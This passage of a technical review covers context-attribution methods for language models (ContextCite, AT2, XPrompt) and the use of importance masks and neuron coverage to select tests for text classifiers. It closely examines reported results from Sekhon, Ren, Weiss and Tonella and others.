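*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) seeks to identify which parts of a context, such as a set of documents, led a language model to its answer to a query. The method removes random sets of sentences from the context at least 32 times and records how probable the original answer remains each time. It then fits a linear function to the results, with one weight per sentence, and uses the weights as the sentences' scores. The removals and the fit must be repeated for each new answer.

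Random removal treats redundancy differently from a mask fitted to find the smallest sufficient set. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the model gives its answer if at least one is present. A mask fitted to this prompt would keep only one, as with "funny" and "moving". With random removal, if each passage is absent half the time, the answer is certain when the first is present and has an average probability of 0.5 when it is absent. The first passage therefore gets a score of 0.5, and so does the second. These scores don't show that either passage alone would have been enough, because a linear function has no term for joint effects. SPEX, described earlier, adds such terms but needs thousands of runs.

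#### Learning which attention heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid new removals for each answer. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Attention weights alone are a poor guide to importance, but some heads may be much more informative than others, so AT2 learns one coefficient for each head. For head h, let aᵢ(h) be the attention that the answer's tokens pay to source i, summed over the tokens of the source and averaged over those of the answer. The score of the source is

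scoreᵢ = Σ θ(h) · aᵢ(h)

where the sum covers all heads in all layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 coefficients.

For example, take a model with two heads:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average attention | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Sentence A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sentence B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Average attention ranks sentence B first because head 2 attends to it strongly. If removing B rarely changes the answer, training lowers head 2's coefficient, and sentence A then ranks first.

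To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the language model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples. In each run, they hid each context token with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it. They then kept the language model fixed and trained the coefficients so that the sum of the visible tokens' scores correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original answer.

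Training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes in total. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, compared with at least 32 passes for a separate fit, so AT2 saves computation once a user has explained about 2,000 answers with the same model. Training the coefficients on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training them on the user's own task, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for sentences.

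In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 identified influential tokens and sentences about as well as separate fits with many removals, and better than gradients or average attention. In one example, a passage about an American football game mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and Phi-3.5-mini states that the shortest was 21 yards. AT2 gives high scores to tokens related to the field goals, while average attention ranks a seemingly arbitrary token highest. AT2 also worked on a reasoning model, where the sources included the intermediate steps the model wrote before its final answer.

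These tests measure how well the scores predict the effect of deleting text, which is also what AT2 learned to predict. The tests are fair to the competing methods because deletion is the common standard, but they share the weaknesses of deletion, including the doubt about inputs with half their tokens missing.

#### Searching for tokens that act together

The third approach looks for a small set of tokens whose joint removal changes the model's output most. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), later renamed JoPA, illustrates the need for this with the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient." The model can guess "doctor" from "patient" and the reverse, so deleting either word alone changes the output little. Deleting one token at a time ranks "his" as the most important word.

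Chang and colleagues considered training a mask with values between 0 and 1 by gradient descent but decided against it. Each step would need a backward pass through a large model, and rounding the final values to 0 or 1 could make the mask worse. The DNA masks of Berman and colleagues showed how much damage rounding can do, although hard concrete gates reduce it. Chang and colleagues argued that a trained mask would be at a disadvantage here, but they didn't test one.

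Their own method searches directly over masks that remove exactly k tokens:

1. Compute one gradient to estimate how strongly each token affects the probability of the original answer.
2. Remove the k tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one removed and one kept token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swap them.
4. Run the model. If the original answer has become less probable, keep the swap. Otherwise undo it.
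5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

If the first selection contains "doctor" and "his", replacing "his" with "patient" in the selection should lower the answer's probability sharply, so the search keeps the change. The method involves no training, and it searches for necessary tokens, whereas most of the masks described earlier identify sufficient ones.

With three tokens removed from each prompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave its original answer the following share of the original probability, where a lower share means that the method found more important tokens:

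| Prompts | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | One token at a time | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| News | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Counselling | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The joint search has an advantage in this test because it optimises the same probability that the test measures. But its removals also changed the meaning of the model's text the most, and the search does not optimise that directly. The large gain on news suggests that news prompts often repeat information.

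The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the one-at-a-time method took 20 to 30 minutes. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the older software scores an answer, adding its tokens one by one. Software that scored the whole answer in a single run would probably narrow the gap.

The methods differ in what they train and what they only sample:

| Method | What it trains | What it samples | Cost of a new explanation |
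|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextCite* | a linear function for each answer | removed sentences | at least 32 forward passes |
| AT2 | one coefficient per attention head, once per model | removed tokens, during training only | less than half a forward pass |
| XPrompt | nothing | swaps between removed and kept tokens | one backward pass and one forward pass per swap |
| Matryoshka attribution | one score per internal part, once per task | budgets and pairs of prompts | 500 to 5,000 backward passes for a new task |

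The sentence masks of Rezaee and colleagues, described earlier, come closest to a learned mask over the prompt.

### Deciding what to explain first

Scores that take little compute can be used to select sentences for analysis that takes much more. In a prompt with 60 sentences, measuring the interaction of every pair in the full text takes 1,831 runs: one with everything present, 60 with one sentence removed and 1,770 with two removed. Measuring only the pairs among the eight sentences that AT2 scores highest takes 37 runs. Testing all 256 combinations of those eight is also practical, and it finds the smallest sufficient set among them exactly. The same search over all 60 sentences would be impossible.

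XPrompt contains a small version of this procedure. One gradient provides a rough ranking, and swaps, which take more computation, refine it. The search ended with a worse set when Chang and colleagues started it from random tokens or chose the swaps without the gradient.

The first pass must not discard what the second is meant to find. Deleting one sentence at a time is a bad first pass because it would discard both copies of a repeated fact. Random removals would keep both copies, but can still underrate a word whose effects cancel out. In the earlier "not good" example, "good" had an average effect of only 0.5, compared with −2 for "not", so a strict cut-off would keep "not" and drop "good", the word it reverses.

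Running the model once more without the low-ranked sentences partly checks the ranking. If the model still gives the same answer, the high-ranked sentences are sufficient. Otherwise, the ranking has missed something and the list of high-ranked sentences should be longer. This check cannot detect a second copy of a fact among the discarded sentences. Removing the high-ranked sentences instead would reveal the copy, because the model would still give the same answer.

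#### Evidence of practical benefit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested one practical use of such a ranking on questions that require facts from two passages mixed with several irrelevant ones. The model answered once, AT2 ranked the passages by their influence on that answer, and the model answered again with only the top few. Across 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than those based on all the passages. Ranking with AT2 improved answers more than ranking with average attention or with a separate fit using 32 removals. Apart from generating the second answer, the AT2 procedure added less computation than one forward pass.

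The gain depends on whether the first answer draws on the right passages. If an irrelevant passage led to a wrong first answer, a faithful ranking puts that passage near the top, and pruning may remove the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

The experiment measures the quality of the model's answers, but not whether people benefit from seeing the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that high-scoring passages could serve as citations, which would help readers check claims against a long document. But they distinguish sources that influenced an answer from sources that support it. A model that learned the capital of France in training may write "Paris" with or without the passage that says so, so the passage scores close to 0 even though the reader needs it. A passage that led the model to a wrong answer scores high, even though it supports nothing true. Searching for supporting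 text may therefore be more useful than faithful attribution for checking facts, but someone investigating why the model made a mistake needs the attribution.

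## How do importance masks choose which tests to run?

A single sentence template can generate thousands of test sentences for a language model, but many of them trigger almost the same activity inside it. Sekhon and colleagues use their word mask and pair mask to select a smaller set.

### Tests from templates

The tests come from CheckList, a method and software tool for finding errors in language models. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed it to need only a model's inputs and outputs. The user lists the capabilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

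- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known labels. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the city in a tweet to an airline, and expects the same prediction.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. If the user adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the sentiment should not become more positive, and the test fails if the score rises by more than 0.1.

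Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they only compare two predictions. For minimum functionality tests, the template determines the label. A template for negated praise might have three slots, as in "I didn't love the food." With 5 negations, 10 positive verbs and 20 nouns, it produces 1,000 sentences, all labeled negative. The failure rate is the share of tests on which the model gives a wrong answer.

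These tests revealed errors that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT classifier with 92.7% accuracy on SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, and a RoBERTa classifier with 94.8%. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

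Some failure rates are less informative. SST-2 has only the labels positive and negative, so Ribeiro and colleagues count a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" is between 1/3 and 2/3. A classifier trained on two labels rarely gives a probability in that range. BERT failed on 94.6% of plain neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and choosing different tests cannot raise that rate by much.

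### Neuron coverage

CheckList does not specify how many test sentences are enough. For ordinary programs, testers often judge this by statement coverage, the share of a program's instructions that ran at least once during testing. Tests cannot reveal a fault in an instruction they never run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports that one European standard requires 100% statement coverage for software at the standard's two critical levels.

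Statement coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the network runs mostly the same instructions on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test.

Ma and colleagues made the measure finer. They take the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, split the range between them into k equal bins, and count the bins that the tests reach:

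coverage = (number of bins reached, over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data range from 0 to 10 and k is 5. Tests with outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five bins, so the neuron's coverage is 0.4. A test with an output of 9 would raise it to 0.6. Outputs outside the range do not count here; Ma and colleagues measure them separately.

A single test normally reaches one bin of each neuron. As *DeepGini* (2019) notes, almost all single tests therefore have the same coverage, which is 1/k. The measure cannot tell which test is best by itself, but it can show what a test adds to others. That is enough for a filter:

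1. Run the model on the next test and record which bin each neuron's output falls into.
2. Keep the test if it reaches at least one bin that no kept test has reached. Otherwise, drop it.
3. Repeat until no tests are left.

A stricter filter keeps a test only if it raises coverage by more than some threshold. The order of the tests matters in both versions, because if two tests reach the same bins, the filter keeps the first one, even if it passes and the second fails.

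The filter also misses new combinations of bins. If two neurons each have a low and a high bin, one test with both neurons low and another with both high cover all four bins. The filter then drops a third test with one neuron low and the other high, even though no earlier test produced that combination. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes alternatives that count combinations of neurons within a layer, or paths across several layers. Reaching a new bin also doesn't mean that a test has found a fault, and *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether higher coverage helps reveal faults in Transformers.

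### COVER and MNCOVER

To apply bins to a Transformer, Sekhon and colleagues count two kinds of neuron. A word-level neuron is one number in the vector at one position, after one layer. An attention-level neuron is one attention weight between two positions, in one head of one layer. Their first measure, COVER, combines the two:

COVER = (W + λ · A) / (W_total + λ · A_total)

W and A are the numbers of word-level and attention-level bins that the tests reach, and W_total and A_total are the total numbers of such bins. The factor λ sets the weight of attention. The example commands in QData's code set λ to 1 and use ten bins per neuron and texts of up to 128 tokens.

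For BERT, the embeddings and the outputs of the 12 layers make 13 sets of vectors, so the number of word-level neurons is

128 × 768 × 13 = 1,277,952

or about 1.3 million. Sekhon and colleagues print 0.1 million, which is the number for a single layer (128 × 768 = 98,304). There are also 128 × 128 × 12 × 12, or about 2.4 million, attention-level neurons. With λ = 1, the word-level neurons therefore make up 35% of the total, whereas the printed figure would make them seem almost negligible. Ten bins for every neuron come to about 36 million bins.

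Many of these neurons may have little to do with the task, which is why Sekhon and colleagues bring in the masks. MNCOVER, short for mask neuron coverage, counts a word-level bin only if the word at that position has an open word gate, and an attention-level bin only if the two words have an open pair gate:

MNCOVER = (W_open + λ · A_open) / (W_total + λ · A_total)

W_open and A_open are the reached bins that pass this check. The masks come from WIMASK. When measuring coverage, Sekhon and colleagues run the model on the full text and use the masks only to decide what to count.

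#### An example with nine pairs

A small model with one layer and one attention head receives two tests, "Simply not good" and "Really not good". Three words give nine attention weights, including the weight of each word on itself. Each weight has two bins, below 0.5 and from 0.5 upwards, which makes 18 bins. To keep the example short, it leaves out word-level neurons. Each cell shows the weight for the first test, then for the second:

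| Receiving word | Weight on the first word | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| first word | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| "not" | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| "good" | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The pair mask keeps two pairs, the weight of "not" on "good" and the weight of "good" on "not".

| | COVER | MNCOVER |
|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 9/18 | 2/18 |
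| After the second test | 10/18 | 2/18 |
| Highest possible value | 18/18 | 4/18 |

The first test reaches one bin for each of the nine pairs, and two of those pairs have open gates. In the second test, several weights change, but only the first word's weight on itself moves to a new bin, from 0.6 to 0.4. This raises COVER by 1/18, so a filter based on COVER keeps the test. MNCOVER stays the same because the gate for that pair is closed, so a filter based on MNCOVER drops the test.

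MNCOVER cannot exceed 4/18, or about 0.22, here because only four bins belong to open pairs but the denominator includes all 18. At that value, the tests have reached every bin the mask leaves open. Dividing by the four open bins instead would give 2/4 after the first test and show how much is left to reach. The choice of denominator does not affect a filter that keeps every test with a new bin, but dividing by all 18 makes the values hard to interpret. The values also cannot be compared between two models unless their masks leave similar shares of bins open.

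The limit of 4/18 holds only while "not" and "good" stay in second and third place. Each gate belongs to a word, but the neurons it opens depend on the word's position. If a longer sentence has "not good" in fourth and fifth place, the same two gates open different neurons, and MNCOVER rises even if the model treats the phrase the same way. Both measures therefore partly reward changes in sentence length or word position alone.

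Dropping the second test would be a mistake if "really" changed the prediction for a reason the masks don't capture. This problem is especially likely with invariance tests, because they change words that should not matter, such as names and places. A rare name may have an untrained or closed gate even though the model reacts to it. MNCOVER can still detect the change indirectly, because attention carries information from the name into the vectors at words with open gates.

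### Filtering CheckList's tests

Sekhon and colleagues applied the filter to 23 groups of sentiment tests, each of which checks one behaviour, such as the response to typos or to changed names. They set the initial size to 1,500 tests, filtered each group at ten coverage thresholds, and compared the failure rate before and after. They did this for BERT and RoBERTa, and for BERT also on nine groups of tests for question pairs, with 200 examples. All changes in the failure rate are in percentage points:

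| | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in size, COVER | 62.99% | 63.01% | 88.86% |
| Reduction in size, MNCOVER | 63.57% | 62.95% | 88.86% |
| Failure rate at the best threshold, COVER | +13.51 | +6.68 | +5.96 |
| Failure rate at the best threshold, MNCOVER | +13.78 | +7.29 | +6.15 |
| Failure rate averaged over thresholds, COVER | +1.10 | −1.10 | −0.96 |
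| Failure rate averaged over thresholds, MNCOVER | +1.55 | −1.85 | −0.33 |

The reported result for BERT is that the test set shrank by 64% while failure detection improved by 13%. These figures use the best of the ten thresholds, chosen separately for each group. Averaged over all ten, the improvement on BERT is 1.55 points, and on RoBERTa the filtered tests fail less often than the full set.

#### The best of ten thresholds

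Choosing the best result favours small sets of tests, whose failure rates vary most by chance. If 30% of the tests in a group fail, five tests drawn at random have an expected failure rate of 30%, but the highest failure rate among ten such draws averages about 62%. This is only an illustration, because the ten thresholds produce sets of different sizes, but a strict threshold can leave very few tests. Sekhon and colleagues do not compare their filter with random selections of the same sizes, a comparison that would have shown how much of the 13.78 points is due to chance.

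A user also could not have picked the best threshold without knowing the failures in advance.

The two headline figures, the failure rate and the reduction in tests, describe different sets of filtered tests. When Sekhon and colleagues changed names in the input, BERT failed 5.14% of the tests before filtering and 100% at the best threshold. To reach 100%, the filter must have removed every test BERT passed, about 95% of the group. The table lists a reduction of only 62.84%, presumably an average over the thresholds. The same mismatch appears for added negative phrases, where the failure rate rises from 6.80% to 99.34% with a stated reduction of 75.99%.

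At the best thresholds, these two groups account for 59% of the total gain on BERT. The median gain across the 23 groups is 3.27 points.

#### The average over thresholds

On BERT, the average failure rate rose in 13 groups and fell in 10. Three groups account for more than the whole gain:

| Group of tests | All tests | After filtering, average |
|---|---|---|
| "Used to, but now" (a change of opinion over time) | 29.87% | 46.75% |
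| Adding negative phrases | 6.80% | 19.16% |
| Changing names | 5.14% | 16.86% |

Across the other 20 groups, the failure rate fell by 0.27 points on average. The first row may also contain an error, because its COVER results are identical for BERT and RoBERTa (53.30% at the best threshold and 46.27% on average), although the two models started from very different rates, 29.87% and 52.73%. The results may have been copied from one table to the other.

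On RoBERTa, the average failure rate rose in 7 groups and fell in 16. The largest drop was in tests that change a person's religion, from 73.00% to 63.64%. Selecting tests at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so the filter did slightly worse than chance on RoBERTa.

#### What the masks add

COVER and MNCOVER use the same bins and the same kind of filter, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the masks. At the best threshold, the masks add 0.27 points on BERT, 0.61 on RoBERTa and 0.19 on question pairs. Averaged over the thresholds, they add 0.45 and 0.63 points in the two BERT experiments but subtract 0.75 on RoBERTa. None of these differences has an estimate of chance variation, and together they give no good reason to prefer the masks.

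In 5 of the 23 groups for each model, COVER and MNCOVER have the same average failure rate to two decimal places. They also remove nearly the same share of tests overall. If the masks closed most gates, each test would reach far fewer new bins, and MNCOVER should drop many more tests than COVER at the same thresholds. The masks may leave most of the relevant neurons open, or Sekhon and colleagues may have chosen separate thresholds for the two measures. They report neither the thresholds for this experiment nor the share of open gates.

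Invariance tests show a slight sign of the problem. When locations were changed, RoBERTa failed 6.16% of all tests, compared with an average of 5.28% after filtering with COVER and 4.44% with MNCOVER. When names were changed, it failed 4.53% of all tests, and the masks had a similar but smaller effect, with a failure rate of 2.57% for COVER and 2.37% for MNCOVER. But when numbers were changed, the failure rate was higher with MNCOVER (0.72%) than with COVER (0.48%).

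#### Question pairs

For the Quora question pairs (QQP), Sekhon and colleagues used a BERT model trained on MRPC, a different paraphrase dataset, which may explain some of the very high failure rates. In two groups, every test failed before filtering, so filtering could not change the failure rate.

Changing a first name in one of the questions supplied two thirds of the total gain at the best thresholds. Its failure rate rose from 63.00% to 100%, but the average over thresholds was 64.49%. After the filter dropped 98.2% of the group, few tests remained to estimate a rate from. (Two percent of 200 tests is four.)

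When the tests changed the same location in both questions, the full group had a failure rate of 5.00%, while the filtered groups had a rate of zero at all ten thresholds. A tester who ran only the filtered tests would have concluded that the model handles locations perfectly.

#### Failures lost and time saved

Sekhon and colleagues claim in their summary that the method reduces the number of tests "while retaining failing tests". A higher failure rate does not show this, because the rate also rises when the filter drops failing tests but drops a larger share of the passing ones. For example, with the average BERT figures, 30.3% of 1,500 tests fail, which is about 455 tests. The filter keeps 546 tests, of which 31.85%, or about 174, fail. A random selection of 546 tests would include about 165 failing ones.

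The harm from losing 281 failing tests depends on how many distinct faults the remaining tests still reveal, which Sekhon and colleagues do not count. If BERT misreads every sentence from one negation template, a few failures are enough to reveal the fault, and losing the rest may do no harm. But a lost test may be the only one that reveals a particular fault.

The filter also reduces work by less than it reduces the number of tests, because it has to run the model on every test and record millions of internal values to measure coverage. The same run produces the prediction, and CheckList supplies the expected answer, so the tester already knows whether a test failed before deciding whether to drop it. A filter like this would save more work where a person has to read or label the outputs.

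### The same coverage with fewer tests

In a second experiment, Sekhon and colleagues applied the CheckList changes to training sentences and measured how many of the resulting tests RoBERTa needs to reach a given MNCOVER. The main text and the caption of the figure give contradictory results:

| Threshold | "Reduction" in the text | "Reduction" in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.17% | 28.83% |
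| 0.0001 | 45.94% | 54.06% |
| 0.001 | 28.52% | 71.48% |
| 0.01 | 11.33% | 88.67% |
| 0.1 | 2.83% | 97.17% |

Each row adds up to 100%. A higher threshold removes more tests, and only the caption's numbers increase with the threshold, so the caption evidently gives the percentage of tests removed and the text gives the percentage kept.

The thresholds are also doubtful. One test reaches at most one bin per neuron, so with ten bins it can raise coverage by at most 0.1. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter could keep hardly any tests after the first, yet it kept 2.83% of the tests in sets that could contain tens of thousands. The figure's legend lists much smaller thresholds, 0 and values from 0.000001 to 0.001, which fit the results better.

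The result is clearest at a threshold of 0, where the filter drops only tests that add no new bin. This cuts the number of tests by 28.83% on average without losing any coverage. At higher thresholds, the filter also drops tests that add a few bins, so some coverage may be lost. The experiment shows that many generated tests are redundant by this measure, but a filter that keeps only tests with new bins is bound to need fewer tests for the same coverage. The experiment does not involve failure rates.

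### Comparing sets of tests

Sekhon and colleagues also used MNCOVER to compare whole benchmarks. Dynabench is a benchmark that people extend in rounds, with a model in the loop, so that each round is harder than the last. Its three rounds of test data, A1, A2 and A3, ask whether one sentence follows from another. The model is a large version of RoBERTa with 24 layers, trained on the training data from all three rounds. With ten bins and λ = 1, the results were:

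| Test data | MNCOVER |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.175 |
| A2 | 0.179 |
| A3 | 0.181 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.182 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 0.185 |

Sekhon and colleagues take the rise in coverage from 0.175 to 0.185 as evidence that the later rounds contain new kinds of input. But adding tests can never lower coverage, and a second sample from A1 would probably have raised it too. The first two rounds, A1 and A2, also reach mostly the same bins. Their coverage is 0.175 and 0.179 separately and 0.182 together, so they share 0.175 + 0.179 − 0.182 = 0.172 of all bins, or about 98% of those A1 reaches.

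The separate values increase from round to round, as one would expect if the later data were more complex. Longer texts would also increase them, because they fill more positions.

All five values are low. Sekhon and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model, much of which may still be unexplored, but the masks could be just as responsible. If 80% of the bins belonged to closed gates, the highest possible value would be 0.20, and the three rounds together would have reached over 90% of the bins the masks leave open. COVER values for the same data would help distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison includes only MNCOVER.

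### Choosing training examples

The last experiment uses coverage to select additional training data. Data augmentation means making new training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by swapping in a synonym or adding a typo. Sekhon and colleagues use 16 kinds of change and search for useful combinations as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the initial set and compute its coverage.
2. Apply two changes to it, drawn at random or taken from a queue of changes that worked before.
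3. If coverage increases and the new sentence is still similar to the old one, add it to the training data and put both changes in the queue.
4. Otherwise, try again, up to a fixed number of times.

The published procedure compares each new sentence with a coverage value computed from the original sentence. Unless that value also includes the sentences already added, the search can add many sentences that reach the same bins.

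They then retrained BERT with the selected sentences, and for comparison with an equal number of randomly selected ones:

| Training data | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.22% | 90.91% |
| With random additions | 90.45% | 90.96% |
| With additions chosen by MNCOVER | 90.41% | 91.03% |

The added data came to 6,541 examples for SST-2 and 14,005 for QQP. Sekhon and colleagues conclude that MNCOVER can improve accuracy on both tasks, and accuracy did rise compared with training on the original data alone. But on SST-2, random selection beat MNCOVER by 0.04 points, which amounts to less than one sentence in either the development or test set. On QQP, MNCOVER beat random selection by 0.07 points. With differences this small and no repeated runs reported, the gains on SST-2 probably come from having more training data, however it is selected.

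## Do importance masks help to test today's large language models?

An arXiv search in late 2026 found no study that uses learned token or pair masks to select tests for a large generative model. The search covered only work since June 2025 on coverage and test selection for language models, and it found only the paper by Ren and colleagues, which uses no masks. Other studies may exist, but the evidence so far is indirect. MNCOVER is a form of neuron coverage, so its value depends on how well neuron coverage guides testing and on whether simpler methods do better.

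### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised neuron coverage to see whether the tests would improve. They added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity to existing attack algorithms, which look for small changes to an input that make a model fail. The tests with higher coverage revealed fewer defects and looked less natural, and the model's outputs for them favoured some classes more strongly.

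Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained models on tests from a coverage-driven search. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the models' quality did not rise with coverage. The search was also less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack.

Earlier studies had nevertheless reported that tests with high coverage find many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests a reason. Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into many small regions. Inputs that fool the network exist throughout these regions, while natural inputs are sparse. A search designed to fool the network will therefore find faults almost anywhere, whether or not it raises coverage.

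Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on Transformers, from small relatives of BERT to a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made slightly altered copies, some that the model still got right and some that it got wrong. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" was harmless, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped the label. They then compared how much each kind of copy added to the coverage of the original texts:

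| Coverage measure | BERT-type models, harmless changes | BERT-type models, errors | GPT-type models, harmless changes | GPT-type models, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins per neuron | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 100 bins per neuron | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Outputs outside the training range | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.221 |

Almost all of the increase occurred because the texts were new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Averaged over all measures and model types, the errors added 0.32 percentage points according to the paper's summary, 0.28 according to its results section and 0.23 according to the entries in its table. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but too small for a tester to use to identify which texts contain errors.

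These results are not a direct test of MNCOVER, although it uses the same kind of bins. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all tokens in the text and leave out attention weights. In a 40-token text, a large change at one token moves the average by only a fortieth of that amount, unless attention spreads the change to other tokens. MNCOVER counts each position separately, so it might detect such a change.

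Coverage did better at guiding test generation. Starting from 1,000 texts, Ren and colleagues produced 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes led to 1,589 errors. When the search kept variants that raised coverage and altered them again, it found 1,604 to 1,815 errors with a single coverage measure and 2,045 with three combined.

That is 29% more errors than with random changes, but coverage may not explain the whole difference. The random baseline, as described, alters only the original texts, whereas the guided search can make several changes in a row. More changes are more likely to cause an error, and also to change the text's meaning so that the expected label is no longer right. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of variants, chosen at random, and alter those again too.

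### Removing redundant tests

A measure that can't detect faults may still be useful for removing tests that resemble each other, which is the main use Sekhon and colleagues propose for MNCOVER. Ren and colleagues found some support for this when they compared 5,000 different texts with a set of the same size made of slight variations on a much smaller sample, and with a larger set of such variations. Coverage should be highest for the different texts and lowest for the smaller set of variations, and BERT's coverage with 100 bins per neuron followed this order, at 0.930 for the different texts, 0.900 for the larger set of variations and 0.859 for the smaller one.

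By their count, the expected order held in 44 of 56 cases, although their tables list only 55. In another experiment, they compared a set of texts from two classes with a set of the same size from one class and a set half that size from that same class. Coverage ranked the three sets correctly in 30 of 33 cases.

These cases are easy because comparing the texts themselves would also reveal thousands of near-copies, without running the model. Coverage is worth the extra computation only if it finds tests that look different but trigger the same activity, and if dropping those tests leaves few faults undetected. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Sekhon and colleagues test this.

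### Ranking tests by uncertainty

A simpler way to choose tests is to start with the ones on which the model is least certain. *DeepGini* does this for classifiers, on the principle that tests near the boundary between two labels are the most useful. If p(c) is the probability the model gives to label c, the score is

DeepGini = 1 − Σ p(c)²

with the sum over all labels. The score is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compare it with other scores, two of which are even simpler:

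- top score = 1 − (highest probability)
- gap score = 1 − (highest probability − second-highest probability)

Suppose a sentiment classifier with three labels gives these outputs for four tests:

| Test | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Result | DeepGini | Top score | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The flight was not bad." | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | fails | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| "The crew was fine." | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | passes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
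| "I loved the seats." | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | passes | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "I didn't love the food." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | fails | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

DeepGini and the top score both rank the tests in the order shown. The gap score puts "The crew was fine." first because the model's two leading labels for it are almost tied. All three scores put "I didn't love the food." last because the model is confident in its wrong answer. If a model confidently misreads every sentence from one negation template, a tester who runs only the top-ranked tests will miss the fault.

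The usual measure of a ranking is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. For n tests, of which m fail,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' ranks) / (n · m) + 1 / (2n)

DeepGini ranks the two failing tests first and fourth, so its APFD is 1 − 5/8 + 1/8 = 0.50, the average for a random order. Ranking them first and second would give 0.75.

#### Results on classifiers

Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings on three image tasks and one text task, each with an ordinary test set and a corrupted one. To average out chance, they repeated the comparison on 100 separately trained models per task. The text task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative with a Transformer, and the corrupted reviews contained typos, wrong autocorrections and badly chosen synonyms:

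| Ranking | APFD, ordinary reviews | APFD, corrupted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini, top score, gap score or entropy | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| Coverage: outputs outside the training range | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| Coverage: two bins per neuron | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Coverage: neurons above a threshold | 26.5% | 30.8% |

The four uncertainty scores tie because there are only two labels. If the higher probability is p, DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), which falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1. The other three scores also fall as p rises. On the image tasks, which have ten labels, the four scores differed by less than two percentage points.

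The APFD of 26.5% in the last row is far below the 50% of a random order. Reversing the ranking would raise it to 73.5%, so a tester who started with the reviews that activated the *fewest* neurons would have done as well as with DeepGini. Reviews that activated fewer neurons therefore tended to produce more errors, contrary to the assumption behind coverage. Perhaps this Transformer's neurons are more active when it is confident. On colour photographs, the same measure scored about 49%, so reversing the ranking would not have helped.

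APFD may undervalue coverage rankings. Weiss and Tonella count every misclassified input as a separate fault, so finding different kinds of errors doesn't raise a ranking's score. For some coverage rankings, they chose each next test because it activates neurons that earlier tests did not. This should increase variety, but it changed APFD by at most 0.02 points on the film reviews.

They also found that the original evaluation of DeepGini favoured it by using adversarial examples. An attack usually stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves the input close to a decision boundary, and DeepGini ranks such inputs first. On handwritten digits, DeepGini's APFD was above 98% with adversarial examples but 87.8% with corrupted images.

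#### What the scores need

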